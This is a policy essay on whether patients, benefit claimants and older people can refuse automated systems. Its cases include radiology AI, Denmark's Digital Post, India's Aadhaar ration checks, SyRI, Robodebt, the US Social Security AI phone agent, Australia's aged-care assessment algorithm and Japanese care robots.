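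Hospitals could reduce these risks. The doctor who orders the scan could mark it as urgent, and the worklist could show that the software had not analysed it, so that nobody assumed a missing flag meant the software had found nothing. Excluding one patient is also possible in principle, since a clinic that sold AI analysis as an optional extra would have to be able to leave it out for everyone who did not pay. How hard it is to refuse depends partly on whether hospitals ask for this option when they buy and install the software.

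### What imaging patients want

McGhee and colleagues surveyed 226 outpatients who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at the University of Alabama at Birmingham in mid-2024. They asked whether patients should have the right to opt out of medical AI "even if the medical doctors believe it is helpful". Of the 224 who answered, 204 (91.1%) said yes, 18 were unsure and two said no.

Most of these people did not seem eager to use such a right themselves. If AI could find disease that a doctor would otherwise miss, 86% would want it used on their own scans. They objected much more to AI working alone, and 65.6% would not accept a screening scan that no radiologist had read. Two-thirds said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine, and the survey did not describe particular uses, so many may have answered without knowing about flags or worklists.

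The survey was also limited to one hospital, and the researchers did not record how many people declined to take part. The wording of the opt-out question may have encouraged agreement, since the positive answer was that patients "deserve" the right. Even so, the majority was so large that most respondents would probably still have agreed if the question had been better worded.

Poorer patients were less likely to want AI that could catch missed disease. Among those with household incomes under $30,000, 71.4% wanted it, compared with about 90% of those with higher incomes. McGhee and colleagues worry that poorer patients, who rely more on emergency departments, might therefore opt out more often and wait longer for someone to read an urgent scan. This concern is reasonable, but the survey did not measure who would opt out. Poorer patients were also less opposed than the richest to having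 a screening scan read by AI alone (45.5% against 81.6%), so they were not more opposed to AI in every use.

Despite their own results, McGhee and colleagues doubt that radiology departments can practically accommodate each patient's wishes. They argue that patients do not choose how a scanner reconstructs an image, and so should not expect to decide whether a radiologist uses AI as an aid. They would ask for informed consent only when AI reads a scan without a radiologist. The comparison is fair for software that sharpens an image, but less convincing for software that gives an opinion on whether the patient has a bleed, because she had the scan to find that out.

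Their own department uses several AI applications but, to their knowledge, does not tell patients or note the use in patients' records, so patients there are far from having a choice. They propose a standard document listing the AI that a department uses, similar to the privacy notices that American hospitals already give out. A patient could at least use it to ask questions before her scan. A guarantee that a radiologist would always read the scan might help many of the people surveyed more than an opt-out would, since most of them wanted the software's help but objected to its working alone.

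## Can a benefit claimant refuse automated decisions?

A benefit claimant can sometimes refuse to deal with the benefits office online, but she can hardly ever stop it from using software to check or decide her claim. If she tries, the office will usually treat her as not having finished her application or answered its letter, and it may not pay her.

A claimant who refuses an identity check may lose the money for this week's food, because only the state can pay her. She has more to lose than a patient who refuses an AI scribe and still sees her doctor, so her agreement to the check is poor evidence that she finds it acceptable. Alston (2019) warns in *Extreme poverty and human rights*, his report as the United Nations' expert on poverty, that claimants may in effect have to give up their privacy to receive social security.

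What a claimant might refuse depends on whether the software controls her access to the service, helps the state investigate her, or decides how much she is owed.

### Denmark's compulsory digital post

Danish public authorities send their letters to an online mailbox called Digital Post. Residents get the mailbox automatically from the age of 15 and must read the letters sent to it, according to the *Digital Post* page on lifeindenmark.dk, the state's guide for people living in Denmark. These letters may include hospital appointments or decisions about benefits.

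People who are unable to use the mailbox can apply to receive paper letters instead. They must meet at least one of eight criteria:

- a physical or mental disability that prevents them from using Digital Post;
- no computer, smartphone or tablet at home;
- limited Danish, which makes Digital Post difficult to use;
- practical difficulties in getting the electronic ID needed to log in;
- a home where an adequate internet connection is impossible;
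- no permanent address in Denmark;
- permanent departure from the country;
- other special circumstances.

The applicant goes to her municipality in person, shows identification and signs a form declaring that she meets at least one criterion, without having to say which. If she can't go, she can give someone else a power of attorney to apply for her. The exemption never expires, and since June 2023 it has also released people from many online self-service systems, including the one for housing benefit. This matters to claimants because they could otherwise receive letters on paper but still have to apply on a website. Some authorities may still send exempt people digital messages under other legislation, for example about student grants.

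Preferring paper is not one of the criteria. A man who owns a laptop but dislikes dealing with the state online would have to give up his devices, persuade the municipality that his circumstances are special, or sign a false declaration. Officials may well accept the false declaration, because he does not have to say which criterion he meets.

The Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data* lists 238,479 people as exempt from Digital Post and 4,860,331 as registered in the first quarter of 2026, so about 4.7% were exempt. The share was around 11% in 2015, when half a million people had exemptions, based on figures in CPH Post's *Quarter of a million people ignoring their digital post* (2015).

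Despite the fall, some people who need an exemption probably have not applied for one. Statistics Denmark counts almost 1,140,000 people aged 15 to 89 as "digitally limited", nearly five times the number exempt. The category includes anyone who feels limited in just one of seven activities, such as online shopping, so many of these people can presumably open a letter in Digital Post. The quarter of a million people in CPH Post's headline were worse off than those with exemptions, because official letters kept arriving in a mailbox they did not read.

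Most Danes seem content with the default. In a 2025 survey, 75% of people aged 15 to 89 preferred to deal with the state digitally (Agency for Digital Government, *Numbers and Statistics*, 2025). Those who stay on paper depend on a shrinking service. Copenhagen Economics' *Two years without the postal USO in Denmark* (2026) describes letters as "a residual service by design", the intended result of government policy. PostNord stopped delivering letters in Denmark at the end of 2025, and private companies took over. RNZ (2025) reported that anyone sending a letter must now take it to a shop or pay extra for collection, so answering on paper takes a claimant more effort than before.

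Denmark's arrangement is nevertheless a real opt-out for people who qualify, with a simple form and no expiry date. But it covers only how claimants communicate with the authorities. If a program calculates housing benefit, it makes the same calculation for a claimant who applied on paper.

### Identity checks for food rations in India

India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. To collect subsidised grain, a member of the household normally scans a finger at a ration shop, where a machine checks the print against the central record. Alston reported that Aadhaar had become mandatory for benefits and subsidies, and that India's Supreme Court upheld it in 2018 with some limits. Claimants therefore have no general right to refuse the check, though the state has promised to feed them if the check fails.

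India's promise to claimants is generous. In *Aadhaar Related Technical Glitches* (2020), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told parliament that "no resident can be denied benefits" because authentication had failed. Guidelines from the central government's Cabinet Secretariat suggest iris scanners as well as fingerprint readers, and printed codes or one-time phone codes when the connection is down. If online checks are not feasible, the shopkeeper can give the grain to anyone who has an Aadhaar number and record it in a register. According to the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian campaign group, the Supreme Court had also insisted that nobody entitled to benefits should lose them in this way.

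Shopkeepers have not always kept this promise. The Hans India (2017) reported that most turned people away instead of using the exception procedure, which at the time required an official to check the documents of anyone without Aadhaar. IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion* cites a 2020 survey report in which more than 30% of people whose authentication failed at a ration shop received no ration at all. The rest received something, so the exceptions (or a second try at the machine) seem to work for most people, but a failure rate of almost a third is very high when the benefit is food.

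About 6.5% of biometric checks fail each month, according to Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis*. The figure covers banking as well as welfare, and it is rough because the article's totals are inconsistent. Failures are concentrated among manual labourers, whose work wears down their fingerprints. A failed check does not always mean a lost ration, but nobody systematically tracks how often the exceptions are used or whether they succeed.

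The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* describes a woman named Oram, who received neither rations nor a pension in the last 16 months of her life because the machine did not recognise her. She had tried to enrol again. The exceptions failed her even though she had refused nothing, so a claimant who declined the fingerprint reader on principle would probably fare no better.

The main defence of the checks is that they stop people from stealing grain meant for the poor. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the reforms in the state of Jharkhand and found that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. But the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors argue in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, that the study produced no experimental evidence that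 less grain went missing after biometric checks began.

In March 2025 India's food ministry extended the checks, telling states to verify everyone named on a ration card by the end of April, including people who never collect the grain themselves. IDR reports that Odisha suspended rice for more than two million people who had not complied. Migrant workers were supposed to be able to complete the check near their work, but a local shop told a painter in Mumbai to go back to his village in Jharkhand.

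A few places have made the checks more flexible. In October 2026 the district of Kushinagar in Uttar Pradesh began to let older cardholders use a phone code when their biometrics failed, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran. National guidelines had suggested phone codes in 2017, though for when connections failed. Kashmir Life's *Face Authentication Not Mandatory for Ration Collection in Jammu Kashmir, Govt Clarifies* reports that people there may decline a face scan and still collect their rations. This small right of refusal covers one method of checking and presumably leaves the others in place.

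### SyRI and the people it scored in secret

The Dutch government assessed people with SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, usually without their knowledge. Danes, by contrast, know that they have a digital mailbox, and Indians can see the fingerprint reader.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, together asked the minister to run a project, generally on a particular neighbourhood. A processing agency combined their records, replaced names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, and more for unusual ones. One sign might be two people who claimed from separate addresses but seemed to live together. If the total reached a preset cut-off, the agency restored the name and passed the case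 to government analysts, who decided whether to issue a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years.

The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts, education and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. Yet the government only had to announce the start of a project in its official gazette. It had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data, or that a risk report named them. They could ask to see the register, but had little reason to ask unless they already suspected they were on it.

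Several civil-rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and in February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology against it. They objected to SyRI's risk model because nobody outside the government could check it, but not to risk profiles as such. The state kept the model secret even from the court, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

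The judges therefore could not tell whether the model was the "simple decision tree" that the state described. They also could not rule out that it linked poverty or an immigrant background with fraud, a particular worry because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The analysts' review did not reassure the court, because their selection method was secret too. The judges also objected that no one independent checked, before a project began, whether it needed so much data. They did not decide whether the risk reports breached Article 22. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, notes that the government did not appeal.

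An opt-out would not have solved these problems. Most people could not have used one because they did not know about the scoring. If the government had told everyone, people with something to hide would have had the most reason to opt out, and officials would soon have treated opting out as a warning sign. Anyone who opted out would also still have lived in a district the state had singled out for suspicion. The secrecy and excessive use of data affected everyone in the records, so the remedy had to cover everyone too, and the court provided one by striking down the legislation.

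Income checks remain possible under the ruling. A benefit office can compare a few relevant records, tell people that it does so and let them correct mistakes. The Dutch judges distinguished SyRI from similar earlier cases, in which agencies had exchanged limited data and justified their risk profiles with objective criteria.

### Robodebt and the cost of not answering

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software and did more harm. Its central mistake was a division sum.

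The Department of Human Services compared the yearly pay employers reported to the tax office with the pay claimants had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed, it told the claimant to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not reply, could not explain it or accepted the employer's total, the department's program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then recalculated her benefit as if she had earned that average every fortnight.

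Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A warehouse keeps a casual worker on its books all year but has shifts for her in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, and pays her A$1,300 in each of those. As the rules require, she claims nothing for the fortnights she works and the full A$500 for each of the other 13.

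Her pay for the year is A$16,900, an average of A$650 a fortnight. The program counts A$650 as her income even in fortnights when she had no work. At that income, her benefit would fall by half of A$550, from A$500 to A$225. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$275 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$3,575 in total. She owes nothing, but with a 10% penalty her bill is A$3,932.50.

Anyone with uneven earnings could be affected by this error. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, explains that students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The department had reason to know about the problem, because its own pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to the inquiry's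 report as quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, talked to the claimant and used their legal powers to get information from employers. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the claimant's agreement. Under Robodebt, the department presented its figure and the claimant had to disprove it, sometimes with details of her earnings from five years earlier, though nobody had warned her to keep her payslips. If she failed, the department could take money from her current benefit or her tax refund, or send debt collectors.

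Refusing to take part was about the worst thing a claimant could do. If she ignored the letter because she did not want to argue with a website, the program could average her income. An opt-out would have helped only if it had put the burden of proof back on the department, so that a claimant who stayed away from the website owed nothing until an official had established a debt. If it had only replaced the online form with a paper one, she would still have had to find the same payslips.

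In November 2019, the department stopped raising debts based solely on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had concealed the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

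The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023), though these sums overlap.

None of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would let a claimant refuse an automated decision. The Commission wanted a clear route to review, a plain explanation on departmental websites whenever a decision is automated, and publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also recommended that people be able to contact the benefits agency online, by telephone or in person, with more face-to-face help for those who need it. This emphasis makes sense after Robodebt, because a right to refuse would mainly have protected people confident enough to use it, whereas an expert who saw the income-averaging rule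 could have spotted the error on behalf of everyone affected.

### Alston's case for a non-digital choice

Alston had warned about Robodebt and SyRI in 2019. He argued that governments often introduced digital welfare systems alongside budget cuts and tougher sanctions, and that the systems made claimants prove themselves to the state when the state should be accountable to them. He also found that policies described as "digital by default" usually become digital only in practice, so he concluded that there should always be "a genuine, non-digital option".

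Government circulars in India allow exceptions, but a woman does not have a "genuine" option if a shopkeeper sends her home without grain. The Danish exemption comes much closer, although it is only for people who can't use the digital route, and Alston's wording does not limit the option to them.

However, an official can type a paper form into the same program, just as a GP's receptionist can enter a caller's answers into a triage tool. Alston's proposal would have helped Robodebt's victims find someone to talk to, but it would not have stopped the averaging unless that person had the power to cancel the debt. It would have done nothing about SyRI. He also called for a proper legal basis, more transparency and systems designed with the people who use them.

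Defenders of automation can reply that human benefit offices also have serious faults. A program can approve a straightforward claim overnight, while a busy caseworker may take weeks, which can cause a claimant to miss rent. A caseworker may also treat applicants more harshly because she dislikes their accent or manner, which a program that never sees or hears them cannot do. Alston himself accepts that automated calculation and scoring offer "many advantages".

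The argument about speed is strong for automated payments but much weaker for automated accusations, because Robodebt's speed only let the department send out wrong debts faster than its officers could have checked them. The argument about bias depends on the rules and the data. The Hague court feared that SyRI might reproduce the prejudices that people hope to avoid by using a computer. Discretion can also help claimants. When Ontario automated its eligibility decisions in 2014, caseworkers resorted to subterfuge to make sure the system treated people fairly, according to research that Alston cites.

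Offering a human alternative still lets claimants choose a faster automated decision. Few would object to software that approves their claim at once. They are much more likely to want a person to decide when the software is about to refuse, reduce or reclaim a payment, so an office could meet most of the demand by having caseworkers make those decisions. This would still disappoint a claimant who did not want a program to handle her claim at all.

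### Reaching a person at the US Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, put an AI telephone agent on its national helpline in 2025. The agent handled nearly 41% of calls that July (Tahir, 2025, *Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash*). It answers questions and does not decide claims, but a caller who can't get past it to a person may never get the advice she needs to avoid a bad decision.

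John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. KFF Health News reported that the agent kept giving him stock answers to more general questions. Pressing keys did nothing, and he reached a human only when the system "glitched or whatever", he said. This is one man's experience in the agent's early months, and he had the advantage of knowing the agency well enough to recognise that the answers didn't help him.

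Telephone service appears to have improved a great deal. According to the Social Security Administration (2025), the average wait fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to seven in September, while the agency served 65% more callers than in the previous year. The agency says its Inspector General found the figures accurate and gave part of the credit to technology and self-service. The average hold time was still below seven minutes in April 2026. NTD's *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes* (2026) gives a figure of 42 minutes for fiscal 2024.

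But these averages do not measure how long callers wait to reach a person. Kathleen Romig, a Social Security expert at a Washington research group, told AARP, an organisation for older Americans, that the seven minutes largely measured the time callers took to choose between self-service and a live agent. The figure left out the wait for a return call, which about three-quarters of callers received. The average can therefore be accurate even when someone who refuses the automated agent waits a long time.

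Callers do seem able to choose a human if the system understands their request and they can wait by the phone. That choice depends on the agency's policy, because federal agencies have not had to offer an opt-out from AI since April 2025. In February 2026 the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, promoted a "digital-first" agency that would keep its telephone and in-person services, according to AARP's *Social Security Chief*. The agency could show how well it was keeping that promise by publishing the full wait, including the time until the return call, for everyone who asks for a human.

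## What happens when assessors may not overrule the algorithm?

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the funding for older Australians who apply for home care. A human assessor, usually a nurse or another health professional, still interviews the applicant and may spend three hours with her if her needs are complex. But the law does not let assessors replace the algorithm's result with their own judgement.

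The Support at Home programme pays for help such as nursing, showering and cleaning so that older people can stay out of residential care. Its Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) consists of a questionnaire and the algorithms behind it.

### From the interview to a funding level

Suppose an 84-year-old widow with early dementia lives alone. She has fallen twice this winter, and her daughter recently found a pan burning on the stove.

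1. An assessor visits or telephones and asks about her mobility, memory and daily tasks. About 24% of assessments take place by phone, officials told a Senate hearing around the end of March 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.
2. The assessor enters set answers and can add notes in free-text fields. If no set answer captures the burning pan, it goes in the notes.
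3. The software converts the set answers into scores and applies rules to place the widow in one of eight funding levels. It ignores the notes. A separate algorithm gives her a priority category, which affects how long she waits.
4. An assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision, checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. He can't choose a different level.
5. The assessor writes a support plan, this time using the notes.

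The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. If the algorithm places the widow one level too low, she loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

At the hearing, the official Julia Atkinson said the notes were "not in any sense meaningless", because they help the assessor write the plan. That is true, but the plan only divides up the money. The assessor can write that somebody should be in the house when the widow cooks, but the budget may not cover it.

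Assessors who may not overrule the algorithm can still use their judgement, mainly in choosing which of the set answers to enter. If a woman says she showers alone and the assessor doubts it, the answer the assessor chooses can change her score. An assessor who expects a bad result may be tempted to choose answers that indicate greater need, much as caseworkers in Ontario resorted to subterfuge after automation. A ban on overrides may therefore leave some discretion in place but make it harder to see.

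### How assessors lost the override

The tool's developers began with prototypes in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors questioned actors playing older people and could override the tool's result. Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. Asked who had made the decision, they said only that it was "made by government".

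Assessors seem to have found out much later. HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) reports that their May 2025 guide, dated about a year after that budget, still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. The guide may have been accurate until the new law began, but it gave assessors little reason to expect the change. In October 2025 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025) told staff to stop using its earlier guide to the new system because some of it was out of date. Assessment organisations reportedly learned of the ban on overrides only days before it took effect.

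A few exceptions remain, such as moving someone to short-term restorative care or end-of-life care, but they don't allow an assessor to give the widow more hours simply because the assessor thinks she needs them.

### The department's reasons

The department's best argument is that human assessors were inconsistent. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that people with similar needs had received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, 20% to 25% of the packages assessors approved under the previous programme were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Differences in need are unlikely to explain a gap that large. People given a strict assessor under the old system had no more choice in the matter than the widow has with the algorithm.

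Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may have left money unspent when they couldn't find a provider or were saving it for when they got worse. The department has said that funding is limited and that standard rules share it out fairly. The independent Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the tool is meant to make assessments consistent, but adds in a submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), that many of the programme's design features also work as "mechanisms for rationing access".

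The department insists that the tool is not AI, because it follows rules set out in legislation and does not learn from data. This seems correct, and fixed rules should be easier to check than a machine-learning model. However, the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, eleven months after the results became binding. In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* (Davy), a public policy scholar at the Australian National University considers the label irrelevant and cares instead whether people can see how the system works, whether professionals can use their judgement, and whether anybody is accountable for the result.

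### The objections of assessors and Lynda Henderson

Lynda Henderson, who sat on the working group that helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become. She says the group meant the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. Henderson is now a home-care client herself, and complains that she pays more than before for what amounts to less help.

Assessors complain that they have become data-entry clerks, and some have left. HelloCare describes a woman with vascular dementia who needed round-the-clock care but whom the tool classed as having no impairment. The case is anonymous and second-hand, but it is the kind of error an assessor could correct with an override, since any nurse in the room could see it. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine has called the tool "unsafe".

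Open Forum objects to how the IAT was designed. To design such a tool well, researchers would first assess many people, record the care they received and find out whether it worked, but no public evidence shows that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. The article also argues that errors compound across the tool's 11 separate instruments, which is less persuasive because the errors can also cancel out. The missing comparison with real outcomes is much more serious, because without it nobody can say how good the funding levels are.

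The algorithm also provides limited consistency. Two women with identical set answers get the same level even if only one of them has started a kitchen fire. Open Forum recommends using the algorithm as a guide, letting assessors depart from it when circumstances justify it, and using the results to improve it. Most of the consistency would probably survive if assessors had to give written reasons for overrides and the department published how often each organisation made them. Overrides would raise costs because few families would ask for one that cut their funding, so the government would have to find more money or let the queue grow.

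### How often a review changes the result

By late March 2026, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests had reached 989 by early June. The old system had 170 in the whole of 2024-25, so the monthly rate was about ten times as high under the new one.

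The department had by then finalised 606 requests and varied or set aside the original decision in 132, or 22%. This percentage understates an applicant's chance of success at review, because applicants withdrew 215 of the requests and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers upheld the original decision in 92, so they changed 59% of the decisions they either upheld or changed. Liao's figures leave 65 finalised requests unexplained, but even if reviewers had upheld the decision in all 65, they would still have changed 46%.

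These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review usually have some reason to think the decision is wrong, and the totals don't show whether reviewers found a mistaken answer or some other fault. A reviewer who has to apply the same rules to accurate answers will presumably arrive at the same level. There were also few requests compared with the more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024-25, which may be because most people are satisfied or because they can't tell from a funding level whether anything went wrong.

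### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate bill

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in mid-April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

In a report on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*. The public could not work out how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two Robodebt inquiry recommendations, one on explaining and reviewing automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit them. The Ombudsman welcomed the information published in October, but could not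 yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment.

The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023, and said it had used the 2024-25 assessments in changing the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing whether people can answer the questions also does not show whether the answers should determine a budget that assessors cannot override. The investigation did not establish whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how many people had received a wrong one, so the scale of the harm is unknown.

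The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests, but the department only "noted" the recommendation.

The opposition senator Anne Ruston had already proposed something similar. Her bill would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the result was wrong. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that the bill had passed the Senate by 2 July 2026, against the votes of the governing Labor Party. It had evidently not become law by late October, because the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no power to replace a result.

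The government has made smaller concessions. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to detect how fast they were deteriorating. Later that month it introduced a way to correct and escalate assessments. After the Senate vote the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised further human oversight. The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year.

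### What an applicant can do

The widow can refuse the assessment. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) has a section on obtaining consent before triage and assessment. But without an assessment she normally gets no funding level, and so no subsidised care. The manual allows approval without an assessment in exceptional circumstances, but disliking the algorithm is unlikely to qualify. She would probably want to keep the interview and refuse only the scoring, but she can't. Her refusal would save the government money and leave her daughter to provide the care.

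If she goes ahead and the result looks wrong, she should first check the answers recorded in the assessment. Since June 2026, an assessor has been able to reopen a finished assessment to fix a genuine error. If the second run gives a different level, the assessor's manager decides which of the two is more appropriate, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). This helps if somebody wrongly recorded that the widow can cook safely. But the manager can only choose between two results from the algorithm, so it doesn't help the widow if every answer was right and the level is still too low.

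The escalation pathway for complex cases has the same limit. Liao reports that assessors can change the system's inputs but not the funding level it assigns. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people challenge decisions about their care, called the pathway "a sensible approach", but wanted independent advocates involved and a clearer way to appeal.

The widow can also ask for a formal review, which may take up to 90 days. The figures suggest this is worth trying, especially if she can point to a particular answer. Finding one will be difficult, because applicants often don't know how the tool scored them. Ninety days is also a long wait for someone who keeps falling. HelloCare reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died while waiting ten months for care, a wait the tool had treated as acceptable. His problem was the priority category, which matters as much as the funding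 level to someone whose health is declining.

A complaint would probably achieve less. The Aged Care Act gives older people a right to make their own decisions about their services, but the Inspector-General of Aged Care points out that the Act's statement of rights imposes duties only on care providers, not on the government when it sets the rules. So the widow has a stronger claim against the company that sends her a cleaner than against the department that decided how many hours she could have.

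Her last option is to accept her assigned level and wait for the route that opens in January 2027. That may be her only way to have a person judge the result itself, if the government lets reviewers depart from the algorithm and counts a case like hers as exceptional.

### Computer-generated disability budgets

Australia is planning something similar for younger people. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, is moving towards computer-guided planning tools that would generate a person's budget after an assessment of her needs. Davy considers this a closer parallel to the aged-care tool than Robodebt is, because in both care programmes a person still conducts an assessment, and a formula with unpublished weights turns disability into numbers.

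Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that putting an algorithm in control and removing humans will damage people's lives. The government's main concern is the size of the NDIS. Around the start of July 2026, a Senate committee recommended passing a bill to amend the scheme, on condition that the government provided a roadmap for the reforms and the states delivered the support they had promised outside it. Ability News reports that the committee was sharply divided. The Coalition thought the bill was underdeveloped, the Greens wanted it withdrawn, and the independent senator David Pocock asked for more scrutiny.

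Davy gives no starting date for the computer-generated budgets and does not describe how participants could appeal against them. Experience in aged care suggests checking whether the appeal rules let a reviewer set a new budget or only order a fresh assessment. A reviewer who could set a new budget could help a disabled man whose needs the formula fails to capture. In a fresh assessment, he would answer the questions truthfully again, and the same formula would probably give him the same budget.

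## Can an older person refuse a care robot?

An older person who has borrowed a companion robot can refuse it by sending it back. A care-home resident can refuse to let a lifting robot touch him, because consent law protects his body. But he still has to get out of bed, so his refusal is of little use unless the home has someone to lift him.

### Lifting, company and reminders

Robots that lift or move people include machines that raise a resident from bed into a wheelchair, suits that protect a care worker's back, and devices that help a person walk or use the toilet. When the robot belongs to a care home, refusing it means asking staff to lift by hand, which is a bigger request than asking a doctor to type up notes. *Robots Won't Save Japan*, James Wright's ethnography of a Japanese care home, describes residents who needed lifting eight times a day and a staff of whom 86% complained of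 back pain. A resident who objects to the suit has a weaker claim, since a person is already lifting her and the suit protects him. If an agency lends a lifting machine to a woman living at home, she can leave it unused, but then her husband may have to lift her.

Companion robots are much easier to refuse. A woman who has one on loan can unplug it or put it in a cupboard, and nobody has to take over a physical task from it. A care home is more likely to keep its robot in a shared lounge, where a resident can decline to hold it but may have to leave the room to stop hearing it.

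Robots that guide exercise or give reminders raise a different problem, because they keep asking. In New Hampshire, a robot called Robbie rolls into Brenda and Brian Marquis's living room several times a day and asks, "Do you want to exercise now?", according to the Associated Press article *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). The couple can decline a session, but the robot will ask again. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that some older people find such prompting intrusive or patronising, or feel that it threatens their independence. People with a robot on loan can change its settings or return it. In a care home, the robot may lead exercises for the whole group, and a resident who objects will miss the class unless a worker runs another.

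### Japanese care homes and Wright's ethnography

In Japan, the care home usually decides whether to have a robot. Since 2015 the central government has given prefectures money to subsidise the purchase, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from Stanford's Shorenstein APARC research centre. Residents meet the robot when staff bring it into the room, without having enrolled in anything.

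In the interview *Relatives and Robots*, Wright describes spending seven months in one publicly funded home, watching how staff worked before, during and after a trial of three robots. Hug lifted residents, Paro was a furry seal that responded to touch and sound, and Pepper was a humanoid that helped with recreation. The home had hoped to save labour, but "the care robots themselves required care", as Wright puts it in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. Staff had to fetch, clean and start them, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them in use and put them away afterwards. The director concluded that none of the three had saved enough work, and they were removed.

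Only the director's refusal counted. Almost all the residents had dementia or a physical disability, and they did not choose to bring in the robots or to remove them. Any resident who had grown fond of Paro lost it because it made too much work for the staff.

One home and three robots are a small basis for judging an industry, and a larger study suggests the opposite. The economist Karen Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. A well-run home may be better both at buying equipment and at keeping staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. The researchers instead used differences in the subsidies, which began at different times and were more generous in some prefectures than in others. If generous subsidies lead homes to buy robots but don't otherwise affect staffing, any staffing difference associated with the subsidies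 must come from the robots.

By this method, homes that adopted robots had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, and less trouble retaining staff. All the growth was in non-regular employees, who are often part-time. The method's assumption may not hold exactly, since a prefecture that subsidises robots because it is worried about staffing may also help homes recruit in other ways.

The study and the ethnography can both be right. Robots can bring extra work and extra staff, because someone has to move them around. But robots that only made work would not obviously make staff more willing to stay, so some of them probably do help. Experience Life, a magazine, reports that the link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots. The home Wright studied was testing other kinds. The magazine also reports that about 26% of Japanese nursing homes had adopted mobility robots. If that figure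 comes from the same survey, it is nine years old and the share may now be much higher.

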